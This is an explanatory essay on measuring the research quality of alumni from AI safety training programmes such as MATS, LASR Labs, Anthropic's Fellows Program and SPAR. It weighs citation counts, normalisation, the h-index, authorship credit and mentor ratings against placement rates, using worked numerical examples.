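# Measuring the research quality of AI safety training alumni beyond job placement

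## What a job placement does not show

AI safety is the field concerned with preventing advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or systems pursuing goals their developers never intended. Since about 2018, several organisations have run training programmes for newcomers to the field. Some are short courses, while others are full-time research fellowships in which participants spend two or three months on a project under an experienced researcher.

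These programmes usually report their results as a placement rate, the share of alumni who afterwards took a job or a funded position in the field. A placement records a hiring decision, which the employer often made before the alumnus had finished any independent research. An offer from a selective employer is some evidence of ability, but it does not show whether the research that followed was sound, original and useful for reducing risks from AI, which is what "research quality" means here.

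### MATS and its placement figures

MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, is a research fellowship with offices in Berkeley and London. MATS counts 631 participants since late 2021 on its home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. Each fellow joins a "stream", the research of one mentor or team, and works full time on a project for 10 to 12 weeks. A research manager checks in weekly and reports to the mentor. MATS introduced this arrangement with the cohort described on its *Winter 2024* page. At the end, the fellows present their work at a symposium. They can also apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS decides based on the mentor's evaluation and its own review of the proposed research, and it accepts about 80% of applicants, according to its *Summer 2022* page.

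MATS cohorts have grown quickly. The winter 2024 cohort had 63 fellows and 20 mentors. MATS's *Summer 2025* page lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and its *Summer 2026* page lists a planned 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS numbers its cohorts in order (summer 2025 is 8.0, summer 2026 is 10.0 and autumn 2026 is 11.0) and adds .1 for an extension, so the extension of 7.0 is 7.1. Some of MATS's records list each person only under the latest phase they attended. In those records, 7.0 includes only the people who did not go on to 7.1, which makes the cohort look weaker than it was.

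MATS says on its home page that 75% of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Elsewhere on its site, it restricts the same figure to "pre-2026 alumni". In a mid-2026 call for applicants, MATS gave 80% for people who had finished before 2025, and in an earlier call it gave "about 80%" with no cut-off date. These figures need not conflict, since recent alumni have had less time to find work, but a reader who sees only one cannot tell how much the cut-off matters.

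A placement rate can combine very different kinds of work, and it can depend heavily on who answers the survey. In MATS's 2024 alumni impact analysis, 78% of respondents were working on alignment, with 49% employed or interning and 29% doing independent research. Only 72 people responded, 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes. If none of the roughly 85 others worked in the field, the share among all alumni of those programmes was about 36%; if all of them did, it was about 90%. The respondents MATS quoted as representative included a founder of a for-profit safety company and a postdoc who worked on other subjects and thought about alignment in their spare time.

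Even when placements are counted perfectly, two cohorts with the same placement rate can produce research of very different quality. Suppose two programmes each train ten people and place eight, so both can report a rate of 80%. In cohort A, three of the eight develop a test for whether a language model is concealing what it knows. The test works when other teams try it, and two AI companies adopt it. The other five publish smaller studies without serious errors. In cohort B, five write papers whose main result disappears when the experiment is repeated on a newer model, two redo existing work, and one moves into operations and does no research. The placement rate can also miss good work by alumni who were not placed. One of the two in cohort A might have returned to an unrelated doctorate and, in the evenings, written the best paper by anyone in either cohort.

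### Paper, author and programme

The quality of a paper, the ability of its author and the effect of the programme are separate, but people often mistake evidence about one for evidence about another. For example, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which MATS features on its home page, is about the tendency of AI assistants to tell users what they want to hear. It has 19 authors, and MATS names one of them, Meg Tong, as its fellow. Anyone with the right background can judge the paper by reading it. To judge Tong's ability, they would need to know what she contributed and would want to see several more pieces of her work, because able researchers have projects that fail and less able ones can succeed with a mentor's good idea. To judge the programme's effect, they would need to know what she would have done that year if MATS had turned her away.

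Citations, ratings, reuse by others and expert review are measures of a paper or its author. They can show what a programme caused only if someone also applies them to similar people who did not take part.

Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programmes for a forum post, *Do AI safety talent programmes work? Nobody has run the study*. She is an evaluation specialist who describes herself as new to AI safety, and she used AI to search for the programmes' claims and checked each figure against the live page. She found no programme that had published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants, and none that had set its measures of success before a cohort began. Two programmes gave the response rate of the survey behind their claims, two printed caveats beside the headline figure, and one gave a full cost per outcome. BlueDot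 Impact, which runs courses and has raised $35 million, claimed that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months but did not define the term. Thomas-Walters estimates that at least $70 million has gone into programmes of this kind.

She argues that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have got there anyway and the employer would not have found someone equally good. Programmes have asked their own participants about the first condition, but she found nothing published on the second by any of the 17. She was struck that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, since people that motivated might well have entered the field without the programme.

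Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design as a remedy, comparing applicants who scored just above the admission cut-off with those who scored just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike, so the programme probably caused any later gap between them. Programmes could use old records without disturbing current cohorts, although she expects most would have to pool their data to get enough people. Her main outcome is full-time work on AI safety eighteen months after the admission decision, and publication is a secondary outcome. Even a flawless version of her study would therefore estimate the effect on employment and on whether people publish, but research quality would need a separate measure. The results would also apply only to applicants near the cut-off, who may differ a good deal from the few who do the most important work.

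Ryan Kidd of MATS replied in the comments that the program's main goal is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, and that it does not claim to be the only reason they get there. He cited the 2024 survey, in which 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, and 10% said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months. He added that Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, had made several detailed internal studies of MATS's impact but never released them. He agreed that a capable independent team would produce a better analysis than an internal one. But he doubted that the field could spare people with the technical judgement this would require, since reductions in existential risk can't be observed directly and short-term proxies may mislead.

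Another commenter answered that surveys of participants are among the weakest forms of evidence, and suggested choosing at random among the best applicants for one round. Kidd objected that time is short and every cohort counts. That is a serious reason not to hold a lottery, but it has little force against Thomas-Walters's design, which would not change who is admitted. Kidd's worry about misleading substitutes is harder to answer, and it applies to anything that might replace the placement rate. Kidd himself suggested one possible replacement, a panel of experts who would assess what fellows had produced by the end of the programme.

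### Judging the measures

Evaluators have four alternatives to counting jobs. They can count alumni's papers and the citations to them. They can ask mentors and employers to rate the alumni they supervised. They can trace uptake, which means other people's use of the work in their own research, products, tests or policy. Or they can have specialists read the work and score it.

Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent measurements give the same result. A measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, everyone who counts the words in a paper gets the same total, but that total is nearly useless for judging whether the paper is right. It also matters how long a measure takes to become informative (delay), what range of people and kinds of work it reaches (coverage), and what resources it requires,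 including the time of senior researchers, who are scarce.

Analysts often use a rank correlation to check whether two measures agree. It is a number from -1 to 1 that shows how similarly the two measures rank the same people. A value of 1 means identical order, -1 means exactly reversed order, and 0 means no overall tendency either way. Here are five invented fellows, ranked by a mentor and by citations.

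| Fellow | Mentor's rank | Citation rank | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chen | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Dina | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Emil | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. When there are no ties, the usual formula for Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is that sum and n is the number of people. With five people, this gives 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

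In a small group, one person can change the correlation a lot. Suppose the citation count puts Ada, whom the mentor ranked first, last and leaves the other four in the mentor's order. The squared differences now add up to 20 and the correlation drops to 0, though the two rankings disagree only about where Ada belongs. Chance can also produce a high correlation in a small group. Two unrelated rankings of five people have a correlation of 0.8 or more about one time in fifteen. With 90 people, roughly the size of a recent MATS cohort, the correlation between unrelated rankings is usually between -0.2 and 0.2.

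### The May 2026 MATS analysis

Few programmes have published data that would allow such comparisons. One exception is the May 2026 MATS analysis, a set of 31 short web reports under the heading *MATS fellow selection*. It joins applications for cohorts 6.0 to 10.0 with mentors' evaluations, reviewers' scores for fellows' written research plans, a tracker of alumni publications and an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025. An anonymous code links each person's records. The analysis was meant to improve the selection of fellows for autumn 2026, so its evidence on research quality is largely a by-product.

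The author writes as "I" and gives no name, but had access to MATS's internal data, so they probably work at or with MATS. There is no sign of outside review. The front page is marked "Generated 2026-05-10", so software may have written some of the text. The author describes cohort 10.0 as having just started, although MATS's schedule had it opening in June.

The records also complicate Thomas-Walters's proposal. For cohort 10.0, about 2,200 people applied, about 600 reached the final stage, about 120 received offers and about 63 more were waitlisted. The waitlisted applicants could serve as a comparison group of people who were nearly admitted. But mentors' rankings determined the final offers, and in cohorts 7.0 and 8.0 each stream reviewed its own applicants from the start. Because there was no single score with a cutoff for admission, a plain comparison of admitted and waitlisted applicants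 looks more realistic for MATS than the design she prefers.

The samples are small. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports mentors' scores for 76 to 106 fellows per cohort. The attempts to predict those scores from applications used data on 37, 58 and 55 people, according to the overview of the cross-cohort reports. The alumni survey had 123 self-selected respondents, and its breakdown by cohort has 4 to 20 people in each row. The author acknowledges much of this and warns against relying on findings from a single cohort or treating the survey as unbiased.

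The written summaries sometimes differ from the tables beside them. The report on the alumni survey concludes that alumni credit MATS with better connections and credentials more often than with better skills, but its table has research and technical skill in first place with 32 mentions, ahead of a stronger résumé with 30 and professional connections with 24. According to the front page, application features explain "at most" about 25% of the variation in mentors' scores, but the figures next to that claim are 34% for cohort 8.0 and 26% for 9.0. Summaries of the mentor scores and of the correlations between measures have similar discrepancies. The tables are safer to rely on, but they also contain errors. For example, in *Do application features predict post-program publications?* the number of 9.0 fellows with a publication is 12 in one table and 13 in another.

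## The case for papers and citations

Papers are public, dated and easy to find, even when alumni have lost touch with the programme. Anyone with the names of the MATS 9.0 fellows could search for their papers and find out whether 12 or 13 of them had published, but nobody outside MATS can check a mentor's score that way. Conference reviewers and the researchers who later cite the papers also usually gain nothing from making a training programme look good.

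Papers also let an evaluator cover every alumnus, whereas a survey covers only those who reply. In MATS's 2024 survey, 68% of the 72 respondents had published alignment research during or since the programme. Because the response rate was low, the share among all alumni could have been anywhere from 31% to 85%. In MATS's 2025 survey, all six respondents from cohort 5.0 reported a publication, but MATS's tracker of alumni publications has one for only 14 of the 26 people it lists under 5.0. The six may have counted blog posts that the tracker leaves out, but people with something to report were probably also more willing to reply.

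Machine learning researchers publish mostly at large annual conferences, the best known being NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Outside reviewers read each submission and recommend whether to accept it, so a programme can't arrange acceptance for its alumni. ICLR accepted 5,355 of nearly 20,000 submissions in 2026, or a little over a quarter, according to UBC Computer Science (2026). Conference juries sometimes give papers awards as well. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, which came out of Nina Panickssery's time in the summer 2023 MATS cohort, won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language processing, according to the MATS home page. A placement rate would count only her later job at the AI company Anthropic.

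### From a list of alumni to a score

The evaluator begins by listing everyone who attended, including people who dropped out or left the field, because starting from the papers on a programme's website would leave out everyone who published nothing. Then the evaluator matches names to papers. Common names produce false matches and some people change their names, so it helps to check coauthors, affiliations and personal web pages.

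The time window should start when the programme begins, because many fellows have already done research by then. The show notes to Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview with Ryan Kidd, describe some tangible research output as "for practical purposes a requirement" for getting into MATS. A lifetime count would credit MATS with work that helped its fellows get in. Work on papers that appear in the first few weeks probably began before the programme too. The window should also be the same length for each cohort, say 24 months from its first day, because papers collect citations for years.

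Studies and people can both appear more than once in the data. One study can have three records if it appears as a preprint (a version that authors post publicly before or without formal review), a workshop paper and a conference paper. MATS's tracker has 584 entries for cohorts 5.0 to 9.0, but its table by cohort adds up to only 382 people, probably because fellows who stayed for an extension have an entry for each phase.

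The evaluator then counts citations, using one database on one day. In one announcement, MATS linked its citation total to a Google Scholar profile. Google Scholar includes many citations from preprints, so it tends to give higher counts than databases limited to journals and conferences. It makes sense to exclude self-citations and to report citations from others in the same programme separately. In the 2024 survey, 63% of MATS respondents had met a research collaborator through the programme, and several hundred alumni who know each other's work can unintentionally inflate the total by citing one another often.

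Finally, the evaluator adjusts for field and year. The usual field-normalised score for a paper is c/e, where c is the number of citations it has received and e is the average number for all papers of the same type, field and year. A score of 1 is average. For a programme with N papers, the mean score is

M = (c₁/e₁ + c₂/e₂ + … + c_N/e_N) / N

Suppose a programme has two papers. The 2023 paper has 60 citations in a field where the average paper from that year has 30, so it scores 2. The 2025 paper has 12 citations against an average of 4, so it scores 3. The older paper has five times as many citations, but the newer one has done better for its age. The programme's mean score is 2.5.

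Adjusting for the year matters a lot in machine learning because the field is growing so fast. ICML accepted more than 3,300 papers in 2025 (Paper Digest, *ICML 2025 Papers & Highlights*, 2025) and more than 6,500 in 2026 (Paper Digest, *ICML 2026 Papers & Highlights*, 2026). Each new paper cites others, so citations are easier to get than they were a year ago. Counts of ICML papers also need adjusting, since about twice as many teams can now have one accepted.

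Choosing the field is harder, because AI safety is not a standard category in the main citation databases. Suppose a paper on AI governance has 8 citations. If papers from the same year average 16 citations in machine learning and 4 in policy, it scores 0.5 as a machine learning paper and 2 as a policy paper. An evaluator can get either score by choosing the comparison group, so they should choose it before looking at the results.

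Citations are also heavy-tailed, meaning that a few papers account for much of the total. If one of a programme's ten papers scores 30 and nobody has cited the other nine, the mean is 3, which looks excellent. The mean is less misleading when reported with the share of papers that rank in the top 10% of their field and year. In this example that share is one in ten, the same as the average for ordinary papers.

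### The h-index

The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index in 2005 to summarise a scientist's record in a single number. It is the largest number h such that h of the scientist's papers have at least h citations each. A scientist whose papers have 100, 50, 3, 2 and 1 citations has an h-index of 3, because three papers have at least 3 citations but fewer than four have at least 4. A scientist with ten papers cited 5 times each has an h-index of 5.

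The second researcher has the higher h-index, despite having only 50 citations and no highly cited papers, while the first has 156 citations and two highly cited papers. The h-index rewards steady output and doesn't count how far the best papers exceed the threshold. If the first researcher's top paper had 10,000 citations instead of 100, their h-index would still be 3. This is a reasonable safeguard against flukes when judging one career, but it discards some of the most useful information about a training programme, whose value may rest on a handful of exceptional projects.

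The index has two further defects when applied to a whole programme. First, adding papers, even worthless ones, never lowers it, because the papers already counted keep their citations. Second, it rises with the programme's size, even if no paper improves. If a programme with ten papers cited 20 times each (h = 10) merges with an identical programme, the new one has twenty such papers and an h of 20. The h-indices of a programme with 631 participants and one with 60 therefore aren't meaningfully comparable.

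Google Scholar ranks journals and conferences by the h5-index, a variant of the h-index that counts only articles from the last five complete years (University of Central Florida [UCF], 2025). Old papers drop out, so the h5-index can fall. It would not help much with MATS yet, because the programme started in late 2021 and a window of 2021 to 2025 would keep all its early papers and leave out only the newest.

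### What programmes publish

MATS has updated its totals often enough for an outsider to follow them over about a year.

| Where MATS gave the figures | Papers | Citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS call closing October 2025 | 115+ | 5,200+ | 32 |
| MATS call closing January 2026 | 150+ | 7,400+ | 37 |
| MATS guide for applicants, January 2026 | 160+ | 7,800+ | 40 |
| MATS call closing June 2026 | 200+ | 12,300+ | – |
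| MATS call closing September 2026 | 215+ | 17,000+ | – |
| MATS home page, September 2026 | 220+ | 19,000+ | 59 |

Another page on MATS's site gives the totals from the September call next to the h-index of 59. The labels also changed from papers on arXiv, a public preprint server, in the first row to "publications" in the later calls and on the home page, so a wider definition may account for some of the increase.

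Over this period the number of papers nearly doubled, while citations grew to more than three and a half times their earlier total, raising the average per paper from about 45 to about 86. Most of the growth probably came from older papers in a fast-growing field, although MATS may also have added older work to its profile. Between the last two calls the total rose by 4,700 citations while MATS added about 15 papers, which could hardly have collected so many when they were that new. The growth therefore doesn't show that recent cohorts are doing better research. MATS doesn't break the totals down by cohort or adjust them for field or year, so they are little help in judging whether its fellows' work is above average.

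The h-index, combined with the paper and citation totals, sets a lower limit on how concentrated the citations are. If MATS has about 220 papers, 19,000 citations and an h-index of 59, then the 161 papers outside the top 59 have at most 59 citations each, or about 9,500 together. The top 59, roughly a quarter of the papers, must therefore have at least half of the citations, and they probably have much more.

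The surveys give a better idea of what a typical fellow produces. In MATS's 2024 survey, the most common form of publication, at 45%, was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers share informal work. A count limited to arXiv would miss those posts. MATS's 2025 survey covered papers at top conferences separately. Adding up the survey's rows shows that 68 of 106 respondents reported some publication since MATS, and about half of those 68 (35) reported a paper at a top conference.

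The 2024 survey also asked alumni how MATS had affected their publications, and 14% said it had brought publication forward by one to six months. Only 8% said it had made the quality "much higher", compared with the 78% who thought the publication might not have existed without MATS. Others may have seen smaller improvements in quality, since the survey also offered milder answers. Alumni therefore credited MATS more with getting papers written than with greatly improving them.

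At London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs, teams of three or four participants spend 13 weeks on a project, and each team writes a paper. According to a call by LASR Labs, four of its five groups in 2023 had papers accepted at NeurIPS workshops or ICLR, and all five papers in 2024 were accepted at NeurIPS workshops. LASR Labs reports that NeurIPS accepted 50% of the spring 2025 cohort's papers. In a later call, LASR Labs lists three papers at the main NeurIPS 2025 conference, including one chosen for an oral presentation, and a best paper award at an ICML workshop.

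A workshop is a smaller meeting attached to a conference, and it usually accepts early work that the conference would turn down. If workshop and conference papers are counted together as "accepted at NeurIPS", LASR's figure falls from 100% in 2024 to 50% in 2025, even though 2025 was probably the programme's best year so far.

In a call for applications that closed in January 2026, Anthropic said that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts of its four-month Fellows Program had produced papers. When it launched the program, Anthropic aimed for every fellow to finish with a paper as first or co-first author. Producing a paper is a lower bar than having one accepted. Fellows also get about $15,000 a month for computing, which makes ambitious experiments easier.

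SPAR is a part-time, remote programme in which participants work 5 to 20 hours a week with a mentor. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* says that most projects lead to published papers or preprints with participants as coauthors, but gives no count. A mirror copy of *Accelerating AI safety talent at scale*, the home page of Kairos, the nonprofit that runs SPAR, lists more than 50 publications and more than 800 people supported. These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that most projects lead to papers. The autumn 2025 round had 309 participants on 80 projects, about four per project. At that rate, 800 people would have worked on about 200 projects, and if most had led to papers, there would be over 100 papers. Unfinished projects could explain part of the gap, and Kairos may leave preprints out of its count.

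MATS reports running totals, LASR reports acceptances, Anthropic reports the share of fellows with a paper, and SPAR reports a rough share of projects. LASR's five papers in 2024 represent the work of 15 to 20 people, while five papers from Anthropic fellows might represent the work of five. An evaluator would have to decide how to divide credit for a paper among the people who wrote it before ranking the four programmes.

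### Dividing the credit

Suppose Priya and Omar attended the same programme and wrote a paper with their mentor and two outside researchers. Priya is the first author, Omar is third and the mentor is last. The paper has 40 citations.

Whole counting gives each author credit for the entire paper. Fractional counting splits the credit equally, so five authors get a fifth each. An evaluator can also credit only the first author, who in machine learning has usually done the most work, or use the contribution statement, a note in some papers about who did what. If the statement shows that Priya ran the experiments and wrote the draft, while Omar prepared one of the datasets, the evaluator might give her half the credit and him a tenth.

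| Counting rule | Priya | Omar | Programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole, adding up the alumni | 1 paper, 40 citations | 1 paper, 40 citations | 2 papers, 80 citations |
| Whole, each paper once | 1 paper, 40 citations | 1 paper, 40 citations | 1 paper, 40 citations |
| Fractional | 0.2 papers, 8 citations | 0.2 papers, 8 citations | 0.4 papers, 16 citations |
| First author only | 1 paper, 40 citations | none | 1 paper, 40 citations |
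| Contribution statement | 0.5 papers, 20 citations | 0.1 papers, 4 citations | 0.6 papers, 24 citations |

The programme can claim anything from 16 to 80 citations for the same paper, but 80 is an error because it counts the paper twice. This error is easy to make when a tracker stores only each person's total, because nobody can remove the shared papers without knowing their titles. Adding totals from different programmes can also count a paper twice. MATS's home page says that Joseph Bloom, a fellow in cohort 5.0, later published *A is for Absorption* as a mentor at LASR, so both programmes have a fair claim to that paper.

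Fractional counting removes the double counting but gives every author equal credit, regardless of contribution. Meg Tong gets one nineteenth of the sycophancy paper, the same as each of her 18 coauthors. The rule also gives people a reason to turn away helpers, because each extra name shrinks everyone's share.

Counting first-authored papers is simple but can mislead. The AI Futures Model, a set of forecasts published as a website in December 2025, has four authors. MATS's record of it lists the second and third, Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner, as fellows. Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that two MATS fellows had worked on what appears to be the same project, one of them as lead author. If he was right, a count of first-authored papers would leave out a project that a MATS fellow led. In mathematics and some theoretical fields, authors are often listed alphabetically, in which case their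 order doesn't reflect how much each contributed.

A contribution statement is the best of these sources where one exists, but turning it into percentages takes judgement, and authors may overstate each other's contributions. For a cohort's total output, counting each paper once and in full seems the most sensible default. For individuals, first or joint first authorship plus the contribution statement gives a better idea of who did the work.

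None of these rules accounts for a famous mentor. A well-known name on a paper probably attracts readers, and the mentor may also have supplied the idea, so two equally able fellows with different mentors could end up with very different citation counts. Comparing the paper with the mentor's other papers from the same year partly corrects for this. If those usually score 4 after normalisation and the fellow's scores 2, the fellow has beaten the field average but has not obviously added much beyond the mentor's name and ideas. Papers that alumni later write without the mentor are more informative, although they take longer to appear.

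### Whether citations only measure attention

Critics object that citation counts measure attention, and that researchers cite papers for many reasons besides quality, such as because a paper is well known, because a reviewer asked for it, or because they think the result is wrong. Normalising the counts corrects for a paper's age and the size of its field, but not for fashion within the field. A mediocre study of a popular chatbot can still outscore a careful study of a problem that few people work on. Defining fields more narrowly helps, but if the evaluator makes them too narrow, each paper has only a few others to compare with.

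Reading the citing papers can correct more of the flaws in a citation count. The evaluator takes a sample and records whether each paper builds on the work, tests it, disputes it or just mentions it in a list. Suppose paper A has 100 citations, of which 80 are passing mentions, 12 come from its own authors, 5 build on it and 3 report that the result did not hold up. Paper B has 20 citations, of which 12 build on it. Paper A has five times as many citations, but most people would prefer paper B after reading the papers that cite each.

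Reading 20 citing papers for each of MATS's 220 publications would take more than 700 hours at ten minutes per paper. A language model could sort the citations first and a person could spot-check the results, or the evaluator could read only the citations to the papers that matter most to the comparison. Either way, the method loses some of the ease that made citations attractive.

Citations also can't reveal errors that no one has noticed. If a dataset contains a mistake and ten later papers use it without checking, those ten citations look like strong evidence of quality. Conference reviewers catch some mistakes, but they work from the paper and rarely repeat the experiments.

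The hardest problem is judging relevance to safety. A method for steering a model's behaviour could collect hundreds of citations from people who want chatbots with more consistent personalities. Counting or reading those citations would show that the method is useful, but neither the reviewers nor the citing authors need to ask whether it makes dangerous behaviour less likely. A governance paper can matter for safety and still collect few citations, because an official who relies on it to draft a rule may never write anything that a citation database covers.

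## The case for mentor and employer ratings

A finished paper rarely shows who had the idea, who did the work or how the authors coped when early attempts failed, but the fellow's mentor usually knows. In MATS's summer 2023 cohort, about a quarter of fellows reported total creative control over their research direction, another quarter picked a project from a list or took one their mentor assigned, and the rest were somewhere in between. If two fellows from opposite ends of that range write equally good papers, their mentors can tell an evaluator which one found the problem and which was given it.

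Mentors can also give credit for work that never becomes a paper. Some MATS mentors tell fellows to worry less about output and to change direction often, so they learn to recognise a promising question. A fellow who abandons a bad idea after two weeks, for the right reasons, has shown good judgement that wouldn't show up in a count of papers.

Ratings are also available early. In winter 2023-24, MATS collected them halfway through a ten-week programme. By May 2026, according to MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, mentors had scored 93 fellows from cohort 9.0, while the publication tracker showed at least one publication for only 14% of the people it lists under that cohort.

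The raters are specialists. MATS describes a "chain of trust" in which it chooses advisers, the advisers choose mentors and the mentors choose fellows, so that the programme can rely on expert judgement in fields its own staff do not know well. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, which examines reviewers' scores for fellows' written research plans, calls mentor evaluations "the cleaner instrument" for telling whether a fellow did well. That phrase expresses confidence in mentors more than the result of a test, because the plan scores agree only weakly with the mentors' scores, and weak agreement can't show which of the two is at fault.

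Mentors also miss things. In winter 2023-24, the median fellow's mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them, and in the previous cohort about half the fellows said their mentor discussed only the high-level details of the project. Fellows also have a reason to hide their problems, because the mentor's opinion affects who gets a funded extension. The research manager's weekly reports partly make up for this. The mentor's own stake in the result is harder to correct for. Mentors chose these fellows and often coauthor their papers, so giving a low score can mean admitting that they chose or supervised badly.

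### From one question to four scores

In summer 2023, MATS asked mentors how strongly they supported each fellow's research continuing. A 10 meant the mentor would be very disappointed if it stopped, a 5 meant they were undecided, and a 1 meant they would be fine with it stopping. The average was 8.1, and 94% of the scores were 7 or higher.

Mentors gave a 10 in 18% of cases, a 9 in 28%, and a 7 or 8 in 48%. Since almost everyone gets at least a 7, a 7 means little more than that the mentor did not object. One mentor later said that they had given 7s and 8s to people they were excited about and felt bad giving anything higher unless it was obviously justified. Another mentor might give a 7 to someone merely adequate. Also, even if the best fellow's research is worth ten times as much as the tenth best's, their ratings can differ by only a point or two. Asking mentors where a fellow ranks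 among everyone they have supervised would spread the answers out more.

The question was also about the research continuing, which depends partly on whether the mentor cares about the topic. For winter 2023-24, MATS asked mentors about the fellows more directly. Their average scores were 7.4 for technical depth, 6.9 for breadth of knowledge, 7.2 for research taste (the ability to choose and adjust a research direction) and 7.0 for theory of change (a reasoned account of how the work would reduce risk). Mentors tended to rate fellows higher than the fellows rated themselves.

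MATS also asked mentors what each fellow could probably achieve within a year if they wanted to. Mentors thought 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41% could get an offer from an AI company's safety team and 16% could found a new safety research organisation. These answers separate fellows much more sharply than ratings of 7 or 8 do, and someone could check them a year later. The condition "if they wanted to" makes them harder to check, since a fellow who published nothing may have preferred to do something else.

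Mentors now score domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment. The mentor composite is the mean of the four, as MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* explains, so it measures more than research quality. A fellow with scores of 9, 9, 7 and 5 has a composite of 7.5, and so does one with 7, 7, 7 and 9, though the first is probably the better researcher. An evaluator interested in the research should look at the first two scores separately, provided mentors distinguish between the four.

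### Halo or common ability

The halo effect is the tendency to let a general impression of someone influence judgements about their particular qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after finding that army officers who rated a soldier highly for one quality tended to rate him highly for others. A mentor who enjoys working with a fellow might unintentionally give them an extra point for domain skill. The impression could form before the fellow arrives. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that in cohort 9.0, fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation had an average composite of 7.65, against 7.31 for the others. That small gap could reflect ability, chance or goodwill towards someone with a familiar referee.

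MATS looked for a general impression using principal component analysis, which finds how much of the variation in several scores lies along a single line. On a chart with domain skill on one axis, research execution on the other and a dot for each fellow, the dots form a long, narrow cloud if the two scores rise and fall together. The first principal component runs along the length of the cloud, and its share of the variance is the share of the total spread in that direction. The second runs at right angles to the first and covers as much of the remaining spread as possible.

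With four scores there are four components. If every pair of scores had the same correlation r, and each score had the same spread, the first component's share would be

(1 + 3r) / 4

Unrelated scores would give 25%, and scores that always moved together would give 100%. MATS found shares well above 25% in every cohort.

| Cohort | Fellows | First component | Second component | Other two together |
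|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 95 | 62% | 21% | 17% |
| 7.0 | 76 | 60% | 23% | 16% |
| 8.0 | 106 | 66% | 22% | 12% |
| 9.0 | 93 | 69% | 21% | 10% |

By the formula, these shares correspond to an average correlation of about 0.47 to 0.59 between the scores. The first component gives all four scores similar weights, so it amounts to a general "good fellow" score. MATS concludes that the halo effect "is real".

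The table doesn't establish that. Someone who knows the safety literature can choose better experiments, and someone who cares about the mission may read more and work harder, so good researchers could score highly on all four qualities because they have all four. Differences between mentors could also produce the pattern, because some mentors give lower scores than others on every quality. The same pattern appears in ordinary workplaces. *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability* describes the "dimension effects" in supervisors' ratings as small, meaning that a supervisor's score depends little on which quality they are rating.

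Mentors do seem to make some distinctions. If their scores were just a general impression plus random noise, the other three components would have roughly equal shares of 10% to 13% each. The second component has 21% to 23%, although the written summary puts it at only 10% to 15%. MATS is right that about 100 fellows per cohort are too few to say confidently what the second component represents. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* offers a clue. In cohort 8.0, applicants' coding test scores had a correlation of about -0.1 with the two technical scores and -0.33 with both safety knowledge and mission alignment. Mentors may have been separating technical ability from commitment to safety, though the contrast was weaker in cohort 7.0 and mostly absent in 9.0.

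A better test would have different people rate different qualities. For example, the mentor could score a fellow's domain skill while the research manager scores their mission alignment, before the two discuss the fellow. If good fellows really have both qualities, the scores should still be correlated. If the correlation comes from one mentor's general impression or strictness, it should mostly disappear.

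### Strict mentors and weak fellows

MATS now pairs about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, so many mentors rate only one or two people. Each score reflects both the quality of the fellow and the strictness of the mentor, and we can't separate the two from a single score. Suppose Lena gives her only fellow, Fay, a 6, and Marco gives his only fellow, Gus, an 8. Gus may be the better researcher, Marco may be the more lenient rater, or both may be true.

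| Explanation | Fay's true level | Gus's true level | Lena's bias | Marco's bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gus is better | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Lena is strict | 8 | 8 | -2 | 0 |
| Fay is better, but Lena is very strict | 9 | 8 | -3 | 0 |

A common remedy is to subtract each mentor's average from the scores they give. Here both fellows would get zero, because each mentor rated only one fellow. The remedy works better in large streams. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, supervised ten fellows in winter 2023-24, so his scores could at least rank those ten. But he had picked them from 30 people in a training phase. If that made his typical fellow stronger than other mentors' fellows, subtracting his average would remove a real difference.

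This problem appeared in MATS's winter 2023-24 data. Mentors at the leading AI companies gave their fellows an average of 7.3 for "value alignment", meaning how strongly concern about AI risk motivated them, while other mentors gave 8.0. MATS thought the company mentors were probably both more discerning and working with less committed fellows, though either explanation alone would fit the scores equally well.

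A second rater can help separate a fellow's quality from a mentor's strictness. Suppose Lena and Marco each spend an afternoon with the other's fellow, reading the fellow's work. Lena gives Gus a 7, and Marco gives Fay a 7. Each mentor has now rated Gus one point above Fay, and Lena has given both fellows one point less than Marco did. One point of the two-point gap between the original scores therefore came from quality and the other from strictness. Real ratings would have more noise, and the swaps need to connect the whole cohort. If mentors trade fellows only in closed pairs, nobody can compare one pair with another. Mentors can avoid this by swapping in a ring, where Lena rates Marco's fellow, Marco rates the next mentor's, and so on until the last mentor rates Fay.

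Alternatively, every mentor could score the same few research reports with the authors' names removed. If Lena's scores average 5 and Marco's average 7, she is about two points stricter, and adjusting for this puts Fay and Gus roughly level. If 100 mentors each scored three reports, at half an hour per report, the scoring would take 150 hours. The adjustment assumes that mentors are as strict about people as they are about reports. It would also be unfair to ask a mentor in AI governance to score a report on the inner workings of a model, so MATS would need a different set of reports for each field, with some mentors scoring more than one set.

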